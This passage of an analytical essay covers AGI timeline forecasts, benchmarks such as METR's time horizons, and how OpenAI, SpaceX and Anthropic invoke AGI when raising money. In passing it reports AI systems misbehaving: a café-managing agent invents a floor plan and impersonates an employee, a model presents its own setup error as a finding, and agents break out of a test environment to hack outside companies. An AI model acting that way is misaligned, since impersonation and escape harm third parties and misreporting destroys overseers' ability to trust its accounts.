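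In these examples, the optimists were wrong about AI replacing people altogether, and the sceptics were wrong about particular skills. This pattern would make sense if AI masters separable, well-defined tasks sooner than expected and whole jobs later. However, the examples are few and hand-picked.

### Surveys and forecasting markets

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When they were asked instead about machines doing every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

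An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled forecast and were reacting to the wording. The date for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The answers also predate reasoning models and useful coding agents, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think now.

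In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from a newer panel, which it surveys repeatedly. The average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI that could outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into weeks. That figure is also a year old, and a lot has happened since.

Forecasting sites update faster. In the four years to early 2025, the central estimate on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points and reputation, fell from about fifty years until the first general AI to about five. The site's detailed criteria make the question easier to settle, but they can miss what matters about a system's abilities. The winning system must pass a long conversation test involving text, images and audio, score well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. A system that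 could replace most accountants might still fail because it lacked a robot hand, while one that passed every test might remember none of it the next morning.

Prices in real-money prediction markets may understate how likely traders think AGI is, because a person who expects AGI to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, has no reason to tie up cash for years betting on it. A market that pays out when a company announces AGI has a clear rule, but its traders are mostly forecasting what companies will announce.

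### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the most quoted measurement in this debate. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also attempted, and rates each task's difficulty by how long those people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Wiblin reports that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024, and about every four months since. By July 2026 the leading models were often completing tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

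Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in July 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, as in the recent trend, AI would reach tasks of that length around November 2028. If each takes seven months, as in the older trend, it would get there around August 2030, nearly two years later. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a reason to expect the slower pace to return. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all computing, that share can't keep multiplying.

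METR has also been running out of tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. They add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

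Even with perfect measurements, the graph would be limited evidence that AGI is near. Wiblin points out that the tasks are cleanly specified software, security and machine learning problems, which may be what AI does best, since a computer can check the answers and training can reward correct ones. The people whose times were used for comparison were new to each codebase, and an employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. Succeeding half the time is also not good enough for most jobs. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the second third.

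Data from inside two AI companies suggest that these gaps are large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete in real use at OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% reliability, the implied length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold gap does not rule out the extrapolation, because it is only about five doublings, or twenty months at the recent pace. If AI is improving as fast on real work as on the benchmark, it will reach any given task length on real work less than two years later. The widening of the gap between June and October is a more serious problem, because if it continues, the delay will keep growing and the graph can't be used to predict it. Four months at one company is a short period on which to base that conclusion, but the change in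 the gap is the right thing to watch.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn such evidence into a date. It describes month by month how AI takes over coding in early 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. In the scenario, progress accelerates explosively through recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

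AI 2027's own forecasters mostly expected things to take longer than the scenario described. Eli Lifland's median for superhuman coders was 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its partners thought. The scenario showed one way events might go if progress was fast, but many readers took the year in its title as the group's best guess.

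The group, AI Futures, has since published revisions, mostly about a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is well short of AGI by most definitions.

| When | What the group forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI takes over coding in early 2027 |
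| Winter of 2025 to 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder: late 2029 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028; Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
| "Q2.5" of 2026 | Slightly earlier again |

The forecasters' new model, released in the winter, gave later dates because they had decided that AI was speeding up research less than they had assumed at the start of their scenario. A weaker feedback loop takes longer to get going. About three months after the model came out, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. The model drew on METR's time horizons, and METR's revised figures, which included longer tasks, showed much faster progress than the old ones. Coding agents had also become useful that winter, which surprised most people who followed them.

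The forecasters' median date for AGI is an unreliable guide, because it moved by about eighteen months in a single quarter. Still, they deserve credit for revising in both directions, since people who revise in only one are probably ignoring something they could have predicted.

#### How the latest forecast works

In the "Q2.5" update, AI Futures conceded that relying on time horizons has a basic weakness, because it is unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. The group now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The simple version of the method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate.

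Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings, so the milestone is about 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. The general formula is

months = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1))

and the answer is sensitive to both inputs.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
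|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The evidence for both is thin. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but employees may overrate a tool they helped to build. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The group based its estimate of the pace of change partly on two Anthropic surveys taken seven months apart. The earlier survey covered some of the company's heaviest users of its coding agent and reports a median, while the later one reports a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months as a compromise between those surveys and the views of colleagues who think progress is slower.

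The group also extrapolated from the revenue of the leading AI company, and the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this striking, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if the same three forecasters hadn't chosen the inputs for every method. They admit that they may have subconsciously favored their existing views. Revenue is especially awkward to extrapolate. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early-2026 rate, it would equal the whole world's economic output by early 2028.

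In a separate check, the group graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, against what has happened and found that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026 and nearly right that Chinese models would trail by about six months. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by now and that the public would care more about AI than surveys show. This record is better than that of most AI forecasts, but the early chapters were the easiest to get right because the dramatic events come later.

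The group uses a demanding definition of AGI, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was less than two and a half years away, and that his and Lifland's forecasts had not converged. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Since they share a model, an office and most of their evidence, their forecasts should probably converge as the date approaches, unless they disagree about something that the evidence so far doesn't bear on.

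All these dates now depend on development going as fast as technically feasible. If Congress passed Amodei's speed limit and AGI arrived in 2033, the forecasts would not have failed, but anyone who had bet on the dates would have lost.

### What AI achieved in 2026

The strongest new evidence that AGI is near comes from mathematics. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, a general language model with no mathematical software listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, ruled out all but one, and then borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few were trying to disprove it.

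In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results are hard to explain if language models only remix their training data, as a sceptic might have said in 2024.

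How strongly this suggests that AGI is near depends on why it happened. Mathematicians can check a proof, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of attempts and reward the good ones. The same is true of code and many games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 was almost no evidence that AGI was near, because the program could do nothing else. By contrast, models of the same general kind now prove theorems, write software and draft contracts. But most of their spectacular results are still in areas where success is easy to recognise.

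Models' judgement has improved less. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Running a business is an even messier test. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, arranged the electricity, hired two baristas and ordered most of the food. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an Andon employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop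 lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly to rent. Most new cafés with human managers also fail. Wiblin says that on this kind of work, the agents have moved from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". No measure shows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, and he considers this one of the most important gaps in forecasting AGI.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

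Epoch AI tried to measure the messy part more systematically by giving six AI models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Graders scored the output against the rubric that Epoch would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% meant Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

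Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The missing items may be the hard ones, so this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but a good one would usually notice before writing up the results.

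The November round tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of conventional benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

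"None on any task" understates what AI can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will always fail at most of what is left. The average matters more, and if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's didn't change. Epoch is one small research organisation, so the result may not apply to a law firm or a warehouse.

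An earlier version of the test included forecasts in a form that anyone claiming AGI is near could copy. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho listed his own tasks and estimated when AI would be able to do each one. He gave AI a 5% chance of analysing data and writing a publishable article about it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. For moving a finished article onto Epoch's website, the odds were 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the middle of 2028. He would count a task as done only if he wanted to use the result. That standard is subjective, but each forecast has a definition of success, a date, a probability and a judge.

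### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built these from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The title plays on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of extremely hard academic questions.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted as passed only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, the average for those five fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

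Even a few per cent matters, because errors accumulate. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show the worst. Whether an employer can leave a system unsupervised often depends on its worst performance.

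The exam is deliberately unfair to AI because its writers started from known AI mistakes. A test built from questions that people get wrong would make people look unreliable too. The result is perhaps more encouraging for AI than the headline suggests, since the best systems correctly answered nearly all of the questions, which some model had already gotten wrong. Most of the remaining errors come from a single weakness in vision that developers can work on directly.

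Both tests make it hard to argue that AGI has already arrived, if AGI means AI that an employer could trust with a whole job. They are much weaker evidence about 2028 because the scores are changing so fast. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, makes a similar assessment in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most jobs.

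### Forecasters with something to gain

Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Legg all work for companies that benefit if people believe AGI is close, so a reader might reasonably discount everything they say about dates. It is hard to know by how much, because they also see unreleased models and may have believed AGI was close before they had these jobs. Someone who thought in 2015 that AGI was a century away had little reason to join a laboratory trying to build it.

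A financial stake can't be the whole explanation for early dates, because some people without the same stake also give them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His median forecast for AI at the level of top experts is before the spring of 2029, within the period that Hassabis gives. Kokotajlo's reputation is tied to short forecasts, and they bring his organisation attention, but these rewards are much smaller than equity in OpenAI.

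Forecasters outside the companies tend to expect AGI later and to spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in AI Futures' latest update, thought the group's model was too confident. He gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which leaves a 20% chance that AI won't fully replace human coders by then. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider effects to take decades. These people have incentives too, since a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect and often a book to sell. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal had no obvious stake, but they were much further off than the companies.

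A company's financial stake matters most when the evidence is its own account of itself. Anthropic's employees reported a much larger speed-up from AI than METR measured among developers. Part of that difference comes from better models and different samples, but enthusiasm can also distort self-reports. A financial stake matters much less for a proof that mathematicians can check or a benchmark score that an outside organisation has verified.

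Fry's date of autumn 2027, from *1,000 Days to AGI*, is earlier than most of these forecasts, including Kokotajlo's. The main exception is Legg's forecast, which concerns only Minimal AGI.

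## How AI companies use AGI to raise money

OpenAI raised money from investors before it had a plan to generate revenue. At an event in spring 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how the company would make money. "We have no idea," Altman replied. OpenAI had given investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said that was all right, but he believed it would happen.

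The technology journalist Brian Merchant argues in *AI Generated Business* (2024) that OpenAI's pursuit of AGI took the place of a business model. He wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Interest rates had been close to zero for most of the 2010s, and investors had grown used to backing companies such as Uber that lost money every year but promised enormous scale. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that said it had no need to make a financial return. By early 2017 its leaders had concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

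Merchant finds that OpenAI has brought up AGI most often at important moments in its fundraising, or when it wanted to remind the press what was at stake. Readers can roughly check this against his own timeline.

| Date | What was happening | What OpenAI said about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Two months after OpenAI announced new funders and Elon Musk's departure | The charter made AGI its central aim |
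| March 2019 | OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise billions | AGI was the stated mission |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion | AGI was in the headline |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invested $10 billion | Nothing explicit |
| May 2024 | A run of scandals | A new model would be a step on "our path to AGI" |
| July 2024 | Three months before a record $6.6 billion funding round | A five-level scale of progress, to be shared with investors |

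Most of the rows in the timeline fit Merchant's theory, but the largest deal doesn't. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, so it finally had a product to talk about, and perhaps companies rely on AGI most when they have little else to show. Merchant also doesn't count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI when it wasn't raising money, so the timeline can't show that it did so more often when it was. When Altman said in January 2024 that AGI would change the world "much less than we think", Merchant took that as marketing too, meant to calm impatient customers. That may be right, but if promoting AGI and playing it down both count as marketing, nothing Altman said could count against the theory.

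In 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was running at $3.4 billion a year, Merchant called the long-term case for generative AI as cost-cutting software "deeply dubious". That judgement has held up badly, as OpenAI took in $13 billion the following year. Altman's 2019 plan to ask an AGI how to make money also turned out to be wrong, since customers started paying long before any AGI existed. But OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it needs investors to believe in something larger than its present sales.

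### What the story does for a company that needs capital

The prospect of AGI makes a company's losses look reasonable to investors. For example, an investor might value a company's existing business at $50 billion and think it has a 2% chance of building AGI first, which would make it worth $20 trillion. That chance is worth $400 billion, so almost nine-tenths of the company's value depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chief executive persuades investors that the chance is 4%, the company's value rises by another $400 billion without it selling anything. A loss of $10 billion a year seems minor next to these sums, and it can even look like a good sign if the money was spent on chips.

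This arithmetic isn't dishonest. Venture capitalists reason in much the same way when they back twenty companies and expect one to pay for the rest. But the arithmetic holds only if the 2% and the $20 trillion are roughly right and the shareholders receive the gains.

AGI also enlarges the market a company can claim. A firm that sells an artificial accountant can compete for what businesses spend on accountants, instead of only what they spend on accounting software. The top level of OpenAI's 2024 scale was AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Merchant compares this with the fully automated factory that owners have wanted since the Industrial Revolution. Merchant thinks this desire explains why frightening talk about AI hasn't put off corporate customers, since a machine powerful enough to be dangerous also sounds powerful enough to replace a department.

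Investors who believe that AI can speed up its own development also have a reason to invest now, because a small lead could grow. In the fast case of the hypothetical laboratory, where each doubling of efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the one before, a rival that starts six months late is half a doubling behind after the first year. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, the rival is almost one and a half doublings behind, though still only six months late. The example leaves out copying, however. Rivals hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, and so far several companies have stayed within months of the leader.

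### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and filed its prospectus in May. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each. The company says it has identified the largest "actionable" total addressable market in human history. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) describes SpaceX as marketing itself to investors as an AI company.

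| Market | Claimed size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Satellite broadband and mobile | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Space | $370 billion | 1% |
| **Total** | **$28.5 trillion** | **100%** |

SpaceX counts the advertising as part of its AI market, which brings that market to $26.5 trillion. Rockets, which made the company famous, account for at most 1% of its total market across all businesses.

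Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, points out that the total is about the size of the whole US economy and larger than the European Union's. An anonymous web page, *How big is big?* (2026), puts it at 27% of world output, and on newer figures for world output it is nearer a quarter. SpaceX leaves China and Russia out of its estimate, so the fairer comparison is with what everyone else produces, and there the share is about 30%. (Revenue and output aren't quite the same thing, because output doesn't count the goods and services that firms buy from each other and use up. The comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

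SpaceX says it drew its market estimates from industry publications, internal research and its managers' judgement. For the space market, it uses a consultancy's estimate of actual spending in 2025. The prospectus's overall list of sources also includes World Bank GDP figures and a report on the digital economy, so SpaceX may have based its estimate of the AI market on the output of whole economies rather than a count of likely customers.

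Analysts put the entire world's spending on information technology, including phones, data centres and consultants, at roughly $6 trillion for 2026. SpaceX's $22.7 trillion figure for business applications is nearly four times that, so it can't be what businesses now spend on software, however it was calculated. It is closer in scale to wages. About half of the world's output goes to labour, which outside China and Russia comes to between $45 trillion and $50 trillion a year, and SpaceX's figure is nearly half of that. To earn close to that much, AI companies would have to sell much of the work that people now do, or add a comparable amount of new output and keep most of the proceeds.

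SpaceX is ambivalent in its prospectus about replacing workers. It describes AI as a way to multiply human abilities, "not as a substitute for human minds". But it is also developing a system called Macrohard with Tesla, and one of the aims, according to the prospectus's glossary, is to "create a fully AI-operated software company". The seller of a tool that helps employees can earn a share of the extra value they produce, while the seller of a system that runs the company can, in principle, earn as much as the company would have spent on its whole payroll.

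SpaceX warns investors not to give its market estimates undue weight and lists as a risk factor that they may prove inaccurate. But it cites "the projected $26.5 trillion-dollar AI market" when explaining why it wants to put data centres in orbit, and says that a shortage of electricity on Earth will hold back the market's growth. That figure is an addressable market, which is an upper limit on sales, but SpaceX treats it as a projection and uses it to justify a further investment.

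#### The AI business SpaceX actually has

In 2025 SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion, including revenue from the social network X. This was about one eight-thousandth of the AI market that SpaceX claims. The division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The rest of the company made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion, because the division built around Starlink, the satellite internet service, earned $4.4 billion while the space division lost $0.7 billion. The AI division's loss therefore left SpaceX as a whole with an operating loss of $2.6 billion. Research and development on the Starship rocket cost $3 billion, less than half of what AI lost, although Lichtenberg attributes the company's loss largely to Starship.

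As the company sought money from investors, the gap between its claims about AI and its AI sales was widening. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI division's revenue was $818 million, barely above its 2025 quarterly average, while its capital spending was $7.7 billion, about three-quarters of the company's total.

In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor and now the division's most valuable new customer, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 chips. That would be $15 billion a year, nearly five times the division's 2025 revenue, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The contract is good evidence that SpaceX can build data centres and find customers for them. But it belongs to the $2.4 trillion infrastructure market and does little to show that SpaceX can win a share of the $22.7 trillion.

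A company that claims an absurdly large addressable market isn't necessarily a bad one. When Uber went public in 2019, it claimed markets worth about $12 trillion. Five years later its revenue was about $44 billion, under 0.4% of that, and it was profitable. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) calls addressable market a "closely watched" metric, which is reason enough for a company to make it large, but it doesn't help investors much in deciding what to pay.

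#### Where AGI comes into it

SpaceX says it believes that AI is "rapidly converging toward AGI", which it describes as the point where machines can reproduce human cognitive abilities and run them at machine speed. The glossary has no entry for AGI, although it defines a "lunar mass driver" and a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, one that uses all the energy of its star.

SpaceX uses AGI mainly as an argument for owning data centres. It reasons that once AGI exists, its value will come from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence", and every duplicate will need chips and electricity, so whoever has the cheapest supply of both will have the advantage. The company believes that only space offers enough power and that only SpaceX can build data centres there at scale in the near term, so by its reasoning this advantage depends on its own rockets.

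This pitch is cleverer than promising to build AGI first. If Anthropic or OpenAI wins that race, it will still need somewhere to run its models, and SpaceX can rent it data centre capacity. But the pitch depends on computing power staying scarce and on orbital data centres costing less than ones on the ground, and both assumptions could prove false even if AGI arrives on schedule. SpaceX expects to start deploying orbital data centres in 2028 at the earliest.

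### Anthropic's plan to close the loop

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and the full document followed in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

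This has some advantages over AGI for raising money. Nobody has to agree on a definition or announce an arrival day, and investors can watch the progress in each new model. It also makes waiting a matter of survival. The evidence for the first part of the plan is fairly good, since METR's staff tentatively attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. It is much less certain that a closed loop would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September that AI's contribution to research was still well short of what a self-sustaining acceleration would need.

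The claim that Anthropic will lose without closing the loop also doesn't show that closing it would be enough to win, so it isn't by itself a reason to buy shares. All the leading laboratories might close the loop within a few months of each other, and each would then have spent a fortune without gaining an advantage over the others.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twenty times what SpaceX's AI division took in during the first quarter. Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, which he describes as disappointing growth by Anthropic's standards. He considers the company profitable despite an $80 billion loss in its accounts. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and he attributes the loss to Anthropic's rising share price, which increased the value of notes it had issued to investors.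 The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

Anthropic may need to sell shares even with that much in the bank, because it has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. At the third quarter's rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue. Anthropic could comfortably afford this if its revenue keeps growing as it has, but it would be in serious trouble if revenue stayed at today's level. By making these commitments, Anthropic is betting that AI will become far more useful than it is now, and people who buy its shares are making the same bet.

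#### Extinction as a risk factor

Prospectuses list risks, and human extinction was an unusual candidate for Anthropic's. In September 2026, while the draft prospectus was still confidential, an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word the risk.

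The State of AI, a website about the industry, saw this as a test. It argued that for five years, warning about existential risk (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) had few downsides for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the careful laboratory. In a prospectus, managers have to say what they believe could go wrong and are legally liable for what they say.

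Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats AI alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic's prospectus toned down the talk of extinction, which is awkward for the company because its chief executive had written weeks earlier that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year. It also weakens the theory that warnings of danger attract investors. If they did, the prospectus was the place to put them, and companies normally have a legal incentive to describe their risks fully, because shareholders find it hard to sue over a danger they were told about. Anthropic's bankers and lawyers seem to have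 thought that people buying shares would prefer not to dwell on extinction. The warnings might still work on other audiences, such as recruits, journalists or officials.

### Promise and danger as advertising

Merchant, one of the critics, concedes that many people at OpenAI clearly believe in the risks of AI, but he calls whether they believe "immaterial" because the risks serve a marketing purpose either way. His best example is from February 2019, when OpenAI showed reporters a text generator and said it was too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI received its most press coverage since its founding, and announced its for-profit arm the following month.

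In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who warn of doom both assume AI is or soon will be immensely powerful, and that both draw attention away from the harm existing systems do to workers and the public. In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory in MIT Technology Review, because belief in it is flexible enough to survive every failed prediction of when AGI will arrive.

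These arguments were more persuasive when the products were weaker. When chatbots couldn't reliably count the letters in a word, a warning that one might end the world did look like a way to oversell it. In 2026, AI systems helped prove famous theorems, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked outside companies. Warnings about such abilities can still be good publicity, but they no longer have to exaggerate what the product can do. Heaven's point about missed dates still applies to some people, including Musk.

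#### Warnings published near fundraising

Critics also point to the timing of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's paper on how far Claude had taken over the company's own research. Anthropic published it three days after announcing its confidential filing. The paper was a warning, but it also described the product in very flattering terms.

A three-day gap between an Anthropic warning and a fundraising event doesn't show that the two are connected, because fast-growing AI companies are nearly always raising money. If a company has six fundraising events in a year, and a critic suspects anything published within two weeks before or after one, the suspect periods cover 24 of the year's 52 weeks, assuming they don't overlap. A warning published on a random day would then look suspicious almost half the time. Showing a real connection would require listing all of Anthropic's warnings, including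 those from quiet months, and checking whether they cluster around fundraising events, which nobody seems to have done.

The paper's content is better evidence than its date. Anthropic warned that the paper's most quoted number, the eightfold rise in merged code, almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. An advertisement wouldn't usually include such a warning, though a careful one might, because admitting a small weakness makes the rest more believable. But the warning also gave outsiders such as Kwa what they needed to lower the figure.

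### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for a speed limit on AI "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Large companies do sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller rivals can't. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so an outside evaluator would cost it relatively little. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic would accept such evaluators but doesn't intend to limit its pace of development on its own, and wants the rest of the plan to apply across the industry. A company that wanted to restrict its competitors would take the same position.

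A company that sincerely wanted to slow down, but was afraid of being the only one, would also demand a common rule. So the demand doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

A required wait after each new model slows the fastest developer most. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has a rival six months behind it. Without a wait, the rival is about 1.4 doublings behind when the leader finishes its fifth doubling. If both must wait 90 days after each model, the rival is only one doubling behind. On these assumptions, the wait shrinks the leader's advantage, so a leader that only wanted to stay in front would have little reason to lobby for it. The audits and risk assessments in the same plan would favour big companies more than the wait would, at least if the law applied to small companies, but Amodei aims it at frontier developers.

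Sacks could reply that the wait gives Anthropic a respectable excuse to save money, or that Anthropic expects the White House to refuse and wants the credit for asking. Either is possible, but the accusation has become hard to test because almost anything Anthropic does can be made to fit it.

### What a motive does and doesn't show

Many of the people who give these warnings have nothing to sell, and most of the argument about AI risk would continue if Anthropic and OpenAI closed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has since spent much of his time on safety and runs a nonprofit. The worry also predates the companies. Gubrud was writing about runaway AI in 1997, when there were no investors to sell the idea to.

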